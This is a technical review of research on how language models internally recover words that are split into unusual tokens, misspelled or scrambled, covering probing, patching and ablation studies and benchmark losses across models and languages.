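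The probe can detect early whether a model will successfully rebuild a split word, wherever in the model the process finishes. Using Llama 2-7B's hidden states after layer 2, it ranks a success above a failure 97% of the time for words inside sentences and 94% of the time for isolated words. A version trained on isolated words and tested on unfamiliar words in Wikipedia sentences still reached 91%. Across the twelve models, scores for isolated words ranged from 76% to 94%.

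The authors leave open whether the same mechanism applies to rare words, technical terms and most names, because canonicity can't be measured for them. Patchscopes failed on these words in more than a fifth of cases.

### Looked up or put together

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention gathers the pieces and the feed-forward steps produce the word. They disagree on how the feed-forward steps do this, and seem at first to disagree on where. One study finds that the word emerges around layer 15 of Llama 2-7B, while the other finds that whether it will emerge is already determined at layer 1 of the same model.

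The two numbers measure different things. The logit lens finds the layer where the word's direction becomes stronger in the hidden state than that of every other token in the vocabulary. Activation patching finds the layer from which the state contains enough for the remaining layers to finish recovering the word. A push with a cosine of 0.053 is too small to show up in the lens, but it can still determine what some 30 later layers build on it. Kaplan and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Patchscopes, which also lets the model go on computing with the state it receives, peaked at layers 5 to 7, long before the lens did, though on a different set of words. The extra pieces in Kaplan and colleagues' randomly cut words probably also account for a few layers of the difference between the two numbers.

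The disagreement about the mechanism is harder to resolve. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the feed-forward steps hold an inner lexicon, from which the model retrieves the word. They found that, with misspelled words, the whole word appears through the lens in the feed-forward outputs a few layers before it appears in the hidden state. Retrieval also collapsed when they removed those outputs, which come from only about 5% of the layers for each word. Busigin and Pinter disagree, based on an experiment in which they multiplied layer 1's feed-forward output at the last token by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, without any step or plateau. They conclude that this rules out discrete retrieval.

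The experiment shows less than that. If r is the rest of the hidden state, m the feed-forward output and c the clean state, then before any further processing the measured quantity is

cos(r + αm, c)

The cosine between r + αm and c changes smoothly with α, and it would do so even if m came from a table with one entry per word. For example, with r = (1, 0), m = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at 0.5, 1 at 1, 0.95 at 2 and 0.86 at 4, which is the shape that Busigin and Pinter report. The smooth curve suggests that the later layers respond gradually to how much of the feed-forward output they receive. To test whether the feed-forward step itself works like a switch, one would have to scale its input, such as the contribution from the three attention heads, and see whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

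The objection also doesn't quite address what Kaplan and colleagues claim. They call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word, unlike a key-value dictionary, and because it may store a word in more than one layer. Such a lexicon is hard to distinguish from a continuous transformation that happens to produce good results for words the model learned in training. The two views could still differ on whether the network holds anything specific to a word beyond general rules for combining its fragments. The probe experiment's rejection of rare words supports stored entries. The case of "advance" plus "d" shows that, if such entries exist, the right letters are not enough to reach them.

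### Text given one letter at a time

The most extreme way to split a word is into single characters. Yang and colleagues split the text of four multiple-choice benchmarks this way (two sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA) and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. They measured how many of the normal tokens they could recover from the models' hidden states and how much accuracy the models lost.

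| Model | Highest recovery score at any layer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 |

Gemma recovers most of the words in its early layers and keeps them. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest only in its middle to late layers. Removing the directions of the early quarter from Llama's hidden states was enough to lower accuracy sharply, while removing those of the words recovered later hardly changed its answers. However, the words recovered early also had their directions removed more times.

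To find out how the letters combine, the researchers blocked attention only between letters of the same word. Accuracy fell a lot when the block started in the early layers, but only a little when it was limited to later layers. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered recovery scores in every model and on every benchmark. This agrees well with the patching results, considering that the models and the method of splitting words were different. The mask is slightly too broad, because it also stops each letter from attending to its own position.

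A blunt intervention like this could break the model in general. To check, Yang and colleagues spelled out the question "What is the capital of France?" and blocked only the letters of "France" from one another. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. So the model still answered with a capital but could largely no longer identify the country. "Frankfurt", which isn't a capital but begins with the same four letters as "France", was also among the top ten at 0.04, so some of the spelling may have reached later positions letter by letter. These results come from a single example.

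The middle row of the table looks wrong at first because Qwen has the lowest recovery scores but loses only a few points, while Llama scores higher and loses more than 30. If the models rely on recovered words, Qwen should lose more than Llama.

Part of the explanation is that the table reports the best layer. Llama's score comes mostly from words that emerge too late to affect the answer, so it overstates how much of the recovery Llama can use. Yang and colleagues found that, within a model family, models with more recovery in the early layers tend to be more robust, and that both increase with size. On the easier ARC questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points, the 3-billion version lost 6.7 and the 7-billion version lost 2.3.

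Model size doesn't explain the difference between families. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B lost 6.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. Mistral-7B's recovery looks much like Qwen2.5-7B's, but Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points and fell to about 25%, roughly chance level with four options. According to the paper, no single architectural feature tested accounts for this.

The method used to detect recovery may be another part of the answer. The score relies on Qwen2.5-7B's input embeddings, which differ from its output vectors, so the model could hold a word in a form that is closer to the output vectors or to neither, and the score would not detect it. Two results are consistent with this. Qwen's accuracy fell when directions defined by the output vectors were removed, so those directions probably held information the model was using. The score is also low mainly for long tokens, with 86% of two-letter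 tokens registering as recovered but only 39% of those with five or more letters. Long tokens tend to carry the content of a question, and a model that had lost 61% of them should not be able to answer 90% of the questions correctly.

However, separate input and output vectors can't be the whole reason for a low score, because the smaller Qwen models use one set for both and still recover less in the early layers than Qwen2.5-7B does. Repeating the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B with its output vectors, or with Patchscopes, would show how much recovery the score misses.

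### How much ability survives an unusual cut

Three instruction-tuned models rebuilt fragmented words well enough to keep most of their normal performance across many tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested them on 20 benchmarks, with tokens either split at random into smaller valid tokens or broken into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept on average 93.4% of its normal score with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Performance declined more when the text was split into more pieces.

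These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because a multiple-choice score can't fall much below the guessing level. On the harder ARC questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single characters, so it kept 42% of it. Counting only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, it kept 14%.

Splitting text into smaller pieces can also help when the task depends on the characters themselves. Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when the text was split into single characters and 66.5% of the time when it wasn't. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people group them, instead of from the left, as its tokenizer does.

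The robustness depends on training after the initial pretraining. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models, which have only learned to continue text, a question in single characters, the models produced strings like "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the output words were common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 79% of the output words were common English words when the training data marked the instruction and the response as separate turns, and 7% when it did not.

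The base models had recognized the words. When asked to repeat a word split into unusual pieces and to correct any typos, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. The researchers conclude that both versions treat the unusual pieces as misspellings, and that the base model imitates the supposed errors because its training rewards continuing a text in the same style, while the tuned model answers fluently regardless.

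They support this with a test that asked the model which of two words was misspelled, a real typo split into its normal tokens or a correct word split into unusual ones. The model scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance. It could also have scored near chance because it detected no misspelling in either word or didn't understand the task, so the imitation in the base model's output is stronger evidence. If they are right, the model doesn't distinguish a correct word in unusual tokens from a misspelled word, and it can already rebuild words after pretraining.

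Nearly all of this evidence is in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers six tasks in 27 languages. Under random cuts, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average about 24% of its score, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma-3-12B 10%. With single characters, the losses were 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively. Llama's loss under random cuts is about twice the 12% that Zheng and colleagues measured in English, but the two studies used different tasks and drew the random cuts differently. On the multilingual version of ARC, accuracy in English held up well in all three models as the cuts became finer, while accuracy in Basque and Dutch dropped considerably in Qwen and Gemma.

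Performance dropped more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more tokens. Models get more practice joining pieces in those languages, but the practice may not carry over to new pieces, because a tokenizer cuts a given word the same way each time. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, so the averages leave out some of the most fragmented cases.

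The extra length of the token sequence is not the main cause of the gap, which largely remained when the test used only unusual cuts within 5% of the normal length. This is expected from the English patching results, where "ad" plus "vanced" and "advance" plus "d" are equally long but only one of them works. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on English questions cut in many different ways raised its accuracy under random cuts from 71.8% to 74.8% across all the languages. But accuracy on normally cut text also rose, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%.

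In a separate experiment, Ghosh and Jyothi represented each sentence by the final-layer hidden state at its last token, then searched for the translation with the most similar vector in another language. Splitting the text at random points or into single characters made the search less accurate in all three models, although the text was identical. The losses were generally smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and largest for Thai. Final-layer vectors partly reflect the model's next prediction, but they would not have changed at all if they depended only on the text. Ghosh and Jyothi don't separate the possible causes of the differences between languages, such as each language's share of the vocabulary and amount of training text.

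## Inserted, deleted and swapped letters

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their splitting experiment on Llama 2-7B with misspelled words to estimate how much harder a misspelled word is to rebuild. They took single-token words of more than four letters and made one random change to each, swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one. "Development" could become "develpoment", which the tokenizer cuts into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", or "develfopment", which it cuts into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". They used the same preceding context and logit-lens test as for the correctly spelled split words.

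Retrieval peaks around layer 15 in both experiments. At that depth, the lens found about 40% of the misspelled words, compared with more than 80% of the correctly spelled words that were split into pieces. Across all layers, it found 66% of the misspelled words and 93.2% of the split words at least once.

The wrong letters probably account for most of the difference, since both experiments used words from the same text and gave them to the model in two to five tokens. Some of it comes from where the tokenizer splits the word, which a typo also changes. Randomly splitting "development" leaves only correct letters in the pieces, while the pieces of "develfopment" include "elf" and "op", which the model has learned other uses for. The misspelled word and the randomly split one can also have different numbers of pieces.

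The shared peak suggests that typos go through the same process as other fragments. If the network first assembled the misspelled string and then corrected it in a separate stage, the misspelled words should appear later. This is weak evidence, though, because the decline after the middle layers may come from the switch to predicting the next token, which would make both curves fall at the same depth.

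The gap between the share of words readable at the best single layer and the share readable at any layer is also about twice as large for typos, at roughly 26 points against 13. Misspelled words must therefore become readable at more varied depths, or stay readable for fewer layers. The lens found the correct word in the feed-forward outputs of at least one layer for 70% of the misspelled words, slightly more often than in the hidden states. (The paper's introduction gives 85% for what seems to be the same measurement.) So for some words, a feed-forward step seems to write the correct word, but that word never becomes the strongest direction in the hidden state.

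Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B recovered more misspelled words than Llama 2-7B, although all three are about the same size.

The model may still understand the other 34%. It could get the meaning of a sentence without using the misspelled word, or represent the word in a form that the lens doesn't show. For this reason, Tsuji and colleagues didn't use the logit lens and instead looked for the parts of the network that respond to typos.

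### Neurons that respond to typos

They asked models to name a word from its definition in WordNet, a lexical database of English. Given "a young swan", the model should answer "cygnet". From 62,643 such pairs, they kept the 5,000 (1,000 for the Llama models) on which each model was most confident of the correct answer. Every model therefore scores 100% on the clean definitions, so any mistake on an altered definition comes from the alteration. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

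Tsuji and colleagues made random insertions into the words that mattered most to the answer. They left out other kinds of typo, arguing that the kind makes little difference. With a single typo, accuracy fell to between 0.86 and 0.96 in nine of the models and to 0.69 in the smallest, Llama 3.2-1B.

Accuracy on this task is an imperfect measure of recovery, because a model may recover the misspelled word and still give the wrong answer. When Gemma 2 9B read "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", it answered "porridge" instead of "gruel", so it had apparently recovered the word but failed at the task. When it read "a native or inhabitant of Srind", it answered "Sringi" instead of "Sindhi", carrying the inserted "r" into its answer.

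To find neurons that respond to the error itself, Tsuji and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of the altered words and the token just before the answer. They did this for the clean definitions, the definitions with typos, and the correctly spelled control with the same number of tokens. If s(n, X) is the average activation of neuron n on dataset X, the score is

Δ(n) = s(n, typo) − max( s(n, clean), s(n, split) )

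Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on typos. Its score is 0.1, because it responds almost as strongly to any word in pieces as to typos. Comparing typos with clean text alone would give it a score of 0.8 and make it look like a typo detector. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

Many typo neurons sit in the last fifth of the layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and in the first fifth in Gemma 2. All the models also have many in the layers in between. Tsuji and colleagues interpret this using an earlier proposal that early layers join tokens into words, middle layers draw on the wider sentence, and late layers turn the result back into tokens for the output. They conclude that Gemma fixes typos while joining tokens, that Llama and Qwen do so while converting back to tokens, and that all three use the rest of the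 sentence in their middle layers.

The experiment doesn't vary the sentence around the typo, so the conclusion about context depends on what other studies found those layers generally do. The late neurons could also be responding to uncertainty about the next token. Late layers mostly predict that token, which is harder after "neg" than after "oung", so a neuron that responds to uncertainty would get a high score without correcting anything.

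For each Gemma model, the researchers took 100 definitions that it still answered correctly after a typo and 100 that it got wrong, and located the typo neurons separately for each group. In the 9B and 27B models, the early layers contained more typo neurons when the answer was wrong. In all three sizes, layers between 20% and 40% of the way up contained more of them when the answer was right. If the early neurons were repairing typos, we would expect the early layers to contain more of them when the answer was right. Some of them may be responding to a word that the model has misread.

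Ablation, or switching neurons off, tests more directly whether typo neurons repair typos. If they do, switching them off should lower accuracy on misspelled text and have little effect on clean text. The researchers identified the neurons on 100 definitions and tested on the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, switching them off lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on definitions with a typo, but also from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed either figure. In the table, the two loss columns show how many more points each model lost without its typo neurons than without random ones.

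| Model | Accuracy with one typo, nothing removed | Extra loss on clean text | Extra loss on text with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.92 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 7 | 12 |
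| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 6 | 11 |

In six of the ten models, removing typo neurons reduced accuracy no more on misspelled text than on clean text, and in Gemma 2 27B the difference was one point. Three of the Qwen models lost five points more on misspelled text, which is the only sign that some neurons matter more for typos than for reading in general. This evidence is tentative because the researchers ran each experiment once, and chance alone can move a figure by a few points. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, removing random neurons raised accuracy on typos from 0.93 to 0.96.

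Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons also process general grammatical or morphological features. WordNet definitions contain many rare words, such as the names of plant families, that the tokenizer splits even when spelled correctly. A neuron that helps process unfamiliar fragments would both respond strongly to typos and matter on clean text.

They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a neuron that helps to fix a typo from one that the typo disturbs. Both would be more active on misspelled text. The ablations don't resolve this either, since a neuron that is necessary for reading clean text can still be disturbed by a typo.

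### Heads that merge the pieces

Tsuji and colleagues applied the same approach to attention heads, with a score for how narrowly each head focuses. At position m, a head spreads its attention over m tokens, and they compared the weights with an even spread:

focus(m) = KL( attention weights ‖ equal weights ) / log₂ m

The result is 1 if all the weight falls on one token and 0 if every token gets the same weight. They combined the values over all positions and texts and subtracted the larger of the clean and split scores, as for neurons. Nearly all the large differences were negative, and these were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. They take this to mean that heads deal with typos by attending more widely to the context instead of focusing on particular tokens.

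Subtracting the larger of the two baselines makes it harder for a neuron or head to get a high positive score, as intended, but it also makes it easier to get a negative one. A head with a focus of 0.60 on clean text and 0.55 on both split text and typos scores −0.05, although its focus is the same for misspelled words as for correctly spelled words split into pieces. The average score was negative in all ten models, as one would expect if this happened often. To show that typos cause a head to attend more widely, the researchers would have to subtract the smaller baseline instead.

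The ablations are hard to interpret for a different reason, since removing random heads also lowered accuracy. Removing the typo heads, the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores (three heads in Gemma 2 2B), lowered that model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.75 on typos and from 1.00 to 0.81 on clean text. Removing three random heads lowered it to 0.80 and 0.87. In the larger Gemma models, removing random heads hurt accuracy more than removing typo heads. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.69 on clean text without its typo heads and 0.35 without 22 random ones.

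Tsuji and colleagues infer that a few specific heads fix typos in a small model and that many heads cooperate in a large one. But a model that gets only 35% of clean definitions right has lost much more than its ability to handle typos. Removing a random 1.5% of the heads from the Llama models left them with 10% accuracy or less on clean text, and Llama 3.2 3B often produced a single character or repeated one word. The researchers note that their head ablation didn't always work well outside the Gemma family.

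Removing one head at a time avoids most of this damage. An informal experiment did this in Llama 3.2-1B, using words with their first two letters swapped and very little context. It measured the model's score for the correct word minus its score for the first piece of the misspelling, which the model tends to repeat when it hasn't recognized the word. Setting the output of one head in the first layer to zero reduced this difference considerably, and no other head had a comparable effect. When asked for the meaning of "comptuer", the intact model described a computer, but without that head it called the word a verb meaning "to be a part of something".

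The head moves information between tokens of the same word, as the heads that Busigin and Pinter found in Llama 2-7B do for correctly spelled words split into several tokens. It does not seem to be specialized for typos. Decoded with the logit lens, its output rarely resembled the preceding piece of the word and more often pointed to tokens that begin with that piece's last letter. The Llama 2-7B heads showed a similar but very faint signal.

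The experiment used only one kind of swap and kept only words that the intact model already corrected. Another head might also take over when one is removed, which would hide the removed head's usual contribution. The same procedure couldn't locate the feed-forward steps involved, because removing any of the first few damaged the model on every task. Still, the experiment suggests that when a word stands almost alone, recovery can depend heavily on one early head, as expected if the network has to join the pieces first.

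### What a typo leaves at the end of the prompt

When a model answers a question, it reads the answer from the last position of the prompt, usually well after the misspelled word. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) traced how damage to a prompt reaches that position. They used a small 10-layer model without feed-forward steps, which they had trained on number sequences, and five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which answered science, commonsense and reading questions. They damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing words with function words, inserting irrelevant sentences, and shuffling the letters inside words.

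The researchers used activation patching, copying hidden states from the clean run into the damaged run at either the damaged or the undamaged positions, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the first layer of the small model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all the effect came from the final position. The five language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

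The start and end of this pattern follow from the architecture. Before the first attention step, the clean and damaged runs differ only at the damaged positions, so patching anywhere else has no effect. After the last layer, only the final position feeds into the prediction. The depth at which the effect moves from the damaged positions to the final one is informative, because correcting the damaged word has little influence after that point. In the small model, the effect moved within the first third to half of the layers.

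Garg and Beck also tested whether the hidden state at the last position can be used to predict if the model will answer correctly. In the small model, the cosine between the damaged and clean states was a good guide, staying near 0.95 in examples the model got right and falling to about 0.40 by the last layer in those it got wrong. In the language models, it was much less useful for shuffled letters, because the states for right and wrong answers often remained equally close to the clean state. A trained probe did better than the cosine, so the states contained information about correctness that their overall direction didn't capture. A high cosine with the clean state therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has understood a misspelled question.

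Using only the state after the first layer, a probe rated a failure as riskier than a success about 78% of the time on average. Flagging the 10% of prompts with the highest risk caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model. But the researchers pooled prompts with very different amounts of damage, and more damaged prompts are more likely to fail, so the probe could do fairly well just by estimating how much of the prompt is wrong. In an analysis of the small model, they ruled out this shortcut by training and testing at one level of damage. The early probe needs the same test.

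A probe could distinguish clean from damaged prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 on the same scale. This is a first sign that recovery, when it happens, does not make the hidden states identical to those of clean text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examined this question more closely for typos.

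Korean typing errors can occur inside a single written character. Each character is a syllable block of two or more letters, called jamo, which typists enter one by one. A slip can produce a different valid syllable or break up the block and leave loose jamo in the text. Most typo studies instead introduce whole wrong characters. Lee and Lee used five kinds of error: a neighbouring key, a missing final consonant, a repeated jamo, two jamo in the wrong order and a missing space between words. In a collection of 729,755 real input errors, 96.2% fitted one of these types.

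One study changed between 5% and 25% of the syllables in 35,030 four-choice exam questions and left the answers intact. Four models of 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters steadily lost accuracy, by as much as 10 points, as errors increased. Missing spaces had almost no effect.

To choose a layer for further study, they used a separate set of 176 questions and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt with and without typos. The score for layer l was

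J(l) = |μ(typo) − μ(clean)|² / ( V(typo) + V(clean) )

where μ is the average state of a group and V is its total variance over all dimensions. A layer scores high if typos shift the average a long way compared with the spread within each group. The highest scores were at layers 9 or 10 in three models and at layer 18 in Qwen3-4B. Jamo in the wrong order gave an average of 0.164 at these layers, a missing final consonant 0.052 and a missing space only 0.009. All of these are small, so the two clouds overlap heavily if one looks at all dimensions together.

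Models fail more often on misspelled questions, so the shift might only reflect that the model is about to answer wrongly. To test this, Lee and Lee started from the average state of clean questions answered correctly and computed one direction towards clean questions answered wrongly and another towards questions with typos. They used the first direction as one axis of a plot and the part of the typo direction perpendicular to it as the other. Questions with typos moved along the typo axis whether or not the model answered them correctly.

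The plot supports their claim less than it appears to. They built the second axis from the difference between misspelled and clean questions, so the misspelled ones have to lie further along it unless the two directions are exactly parallel, which is very unlikely in a space of thousands of dimensions. The angle between the two directions would be more informative. Correctly answered questions also shifted, which doesn't follow from how they built the axis, so a misspelled question can get the right answer and still have a recognizably different hidden state.

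The probes give better evidence for this. For each type of jamo error, Lee and Lee trained a probe on the other three types and tested it on different questions containing the fourth. Averaged over the four types, the probe ranked a misspelled question above a clean one 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Even when only 5% of the syllables contained an error, the figure was 79% to 85%. The probe therefore detects something that different typos have in common and that is still present at the end of the prompt. This result doesn't show whether the network recovered any particular word, because the probe reads a single state that summarizes the whole question.

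### Making models more tolerant

Lee and Lee had models write out their reasoning before answering only when the probe detected a probable typo, and otherwise answer immediately. With jamo in the wrong order, this raised the accuracy of EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean–English model, from 41.4% to 44.7%. Reasoning on every question gave 44.8%, but the selective method used about 37% fewer output tokens on average across the models.

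However, reasoning also helped on clean questions, often more than on misspelled ones, so it didn't specifically repair the damage. In Qwen3-4B, neighbouring-key errors lowered the score by 3.7 points when the model answered directly and by 5.8 points when it always reasoned first. The drop also grew in two of the other models and shrank only in EXAONE 7.8B, from 3.5 to 2.8 points.

To measure the probe's own contribution, Lee and Lee compared its choices with a random selection of the same size on the 7,311 questions that all four models had answered correctly without typos. With errors in 5% of the syllables, the difference was negligible. With 25%, the probe's choices were only 0.8 to 2.3 points better, so most of the total gain on the main benchmark probably comes from reasoning in general.

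Warning the model in the prompt that the question might contain typos helped little, and on a set of mathematics problems it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean questions from 34% to 18%. Correcting the text beforehand with a Korean grammar model didn't work reliably either. It fixed simple cases but missed errors that looked valid. When the text was heavily corrupted, it sometimes wrote a fluent question with a different meaning. For example, it turned a question about accounting information into one about information.

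Training on damaged text is a more direct approach. Garg and Beck trained their small model further on sequences in which half the numbers were wrong or missing. It could then get half the answers right at 90% damage, up from 40% before, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely fell. When 90% of the training data was damaged in this way, accuracy on clean sequences fell to 0.60. Training on damaged text, including text with shuffled letters, generally helped Llama 3-8B too, but the gains were clear mainly on reading questions, and no single amount of damage worked best in every case.

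### Larger models and more typos

In Tsuji and colleagues' experiment, the larger models in each family kept more of their accuracy as the number of typos per definition rose from 1 to 16. The advantage is clearest among the smallest models. With one typo, Llama 3.2-1B answered 69% of the definitions correctly, the 3B model 90% and Llama 3.1 8B 94%. Among the Qwen models, accuracy rose only from 92% to 96% between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

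The design may have somewhat favoured the larger models. The researchers chose which words to misspell using the smallest model with the same tokenizer, so the typos were in the words that model relied on most. Those aren't necessarily the words that mattered most to the larger models.

Typo neurons responded more strongly to 16 typos than to one. The number of neurons exceeding the threshold from the single-typo experiment rose considerably in most models, but not in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suggest that typo neurons in large models can handle any number of typos. Large models might equally be less disturbed by additional errors, and the method still can't distinguish between these explanations. In every model, most of the neurons that ranked highest with one typo were also among the highest with 16.

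Larger models had less of an advantage on more realistic tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages, on tasks that included translation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The program used in the study imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces letters with ones on neighbouring keys and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. It also puts more errors in long words and leaves numbers unchanged.

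With typos in 10% of the words, the average score fell by 9.9% for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 5.7% for the 4-billion model and 3.7% for the 12-billion model. Their scores without typos were about 21, 49 and 59, so each model lost between two and three points. The larger models' percentage losses were smaller because their scores were higher.

Lee and Lee's results are similar. Averaged over all amounts of damage, jamo in the wrong order lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for EXAONE 7.8B and 3.5 points for EXAONE 2.4B. The larger model is more accurate to begin with, so it makes sense to count only the points above the 25% that guessing would give. The larger model lost 26% of those points and the smaller one 21%. For the other three kinds of jamo error, the two models lost nearly the same share. Two much larger systems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, also lost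 accuracy, and again much more from jamo errors than from missing spaces.

The task matters at least as much as the size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models lost hardly any accuracy with 10% typos when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% typo rate. Models may be less able to ignore a word in a mathematics problem, because each one can change the calculation.

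These studies measure models' answers, so they don't show whether larger models recover more misspelled words internally. For text split into single letters, Yang and colleagues found more early recovery in the larger models of a family. None of the typo studies here includes a comparable measurement. Models of nearly equal size can also differ, as Llama 3-8B did better than Llama 2-7B in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

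One difference may be how often a model encountered similar errors in training. Zhao and colleagues compared keyboard typos with random insertions, deletions and swaps. The models coped better with the keyboard typos, which are probably more common in their training text. An experiment that inserts a random letter or digit, such as the 5 in "s5wan", may therefore underestimate how well a model recovers from the mistakes people actually make.

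## Scrambled words and the role of context

A typing error usually affects one or two letters of a word, while in typoglycemia all the letters between the first and the last can change places. The belief that people read such text without difficulty comes from a message that spread on the internet in the early 2000s and credited the discovery to a Cambridge University study that did not exist. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge wrote a page explaining which of the message's claims are true.

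### What scrambling costs human readers

In 2006, Rayner, White, Johnson and Liversedge recorded people's eye movements to measure how much jumbled letters slow reading. According to a summary of the experiment, *jumbled letters*, people read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. They slowed by 11% to 227 when the jumbled letters were inside the words, by 26% to 189 when they were at the end and by 36% to 163 when they were at the beginning. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* found the same order. In sentences that take about three seconds to read, swapping letters added roughly 0.3 seconds when they were inside the words, 0.5 at the end and 0.9 at the beginning.

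The 11% comes from mild scrambling. *Reading without spaces* illustrates the 2006 experiment with the sentence "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help", in which each altered word has two neighbouring letters swapped. People read such sentences fairly fluently, but their eyes rested longer on the words and went back more often. Reading gets harder as the swapped letters get farther apart, according to the research review in *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*. The review also cites evidence that people identify these words more easily in a meaningful sentence than in isolation.

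### Early tests on language models

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, asked models to restore scrambled sentences from news stories that were too recent for the models to have memorized. They scored the results by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

recovery rate = 1 − distance(original, restored) / distance(original, scrambled)

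GPT-4 scored about 97% when the first and last letters stayed in place and 96% when every letter of every word could move. It could turn "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" back into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 90% to 73%. Without examples in the prompt, none of the open models scored above zero on fully scrambled text, which means their answers were no closer to the original than the scrambled input was.

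Restoring a sentence is an unusual task, so the researchers also asked questions about scrambled passages. As a lower limit, they used accuracy on passages whose letters had been replaced with random ones. Even with every word fully scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy was 87.8% of the way from this limit to its accuracy on clean passages.

Another test kept two letters of each word in place and varied which two. Models generally did best when these were the first and last letters, next best with the first letter and a random one, and worst with two random ones. The first letter therefore seems to matter most to models, as it does to people.

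Cao and colleagues couldn't examine GPT-4 itself, so they tested one possible explanation on Llama 2-13B. They trained it further on simple Wikipedia articles in which some words were scrambled. Afterwards it could partly restore fully scrambled sentences and did better than Falcon-180B, a model almost 14 times its size. Training on text with only adjacent swaps, which resemble ordinary typos, helped about as much when the first and last letters stayed in place. Models may therefore learn to read scrambled words partly from typos in their training text.

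*Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on more tasks. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

| Model | Maths, clean | Maths, inner letters shuffled | Maths, all letters shuffled | Yes/no, clean | Yes/no, inner letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 75.7% | 70.7% |
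| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 59.5% | 15.8% | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

The losses on the yes/no questions are small partly because guessing already scores about 50%. A long passage may also state the relevant fact in words the model can still read after scrambling, while a maths problem becomes unsolvable if the model misreads one important word.

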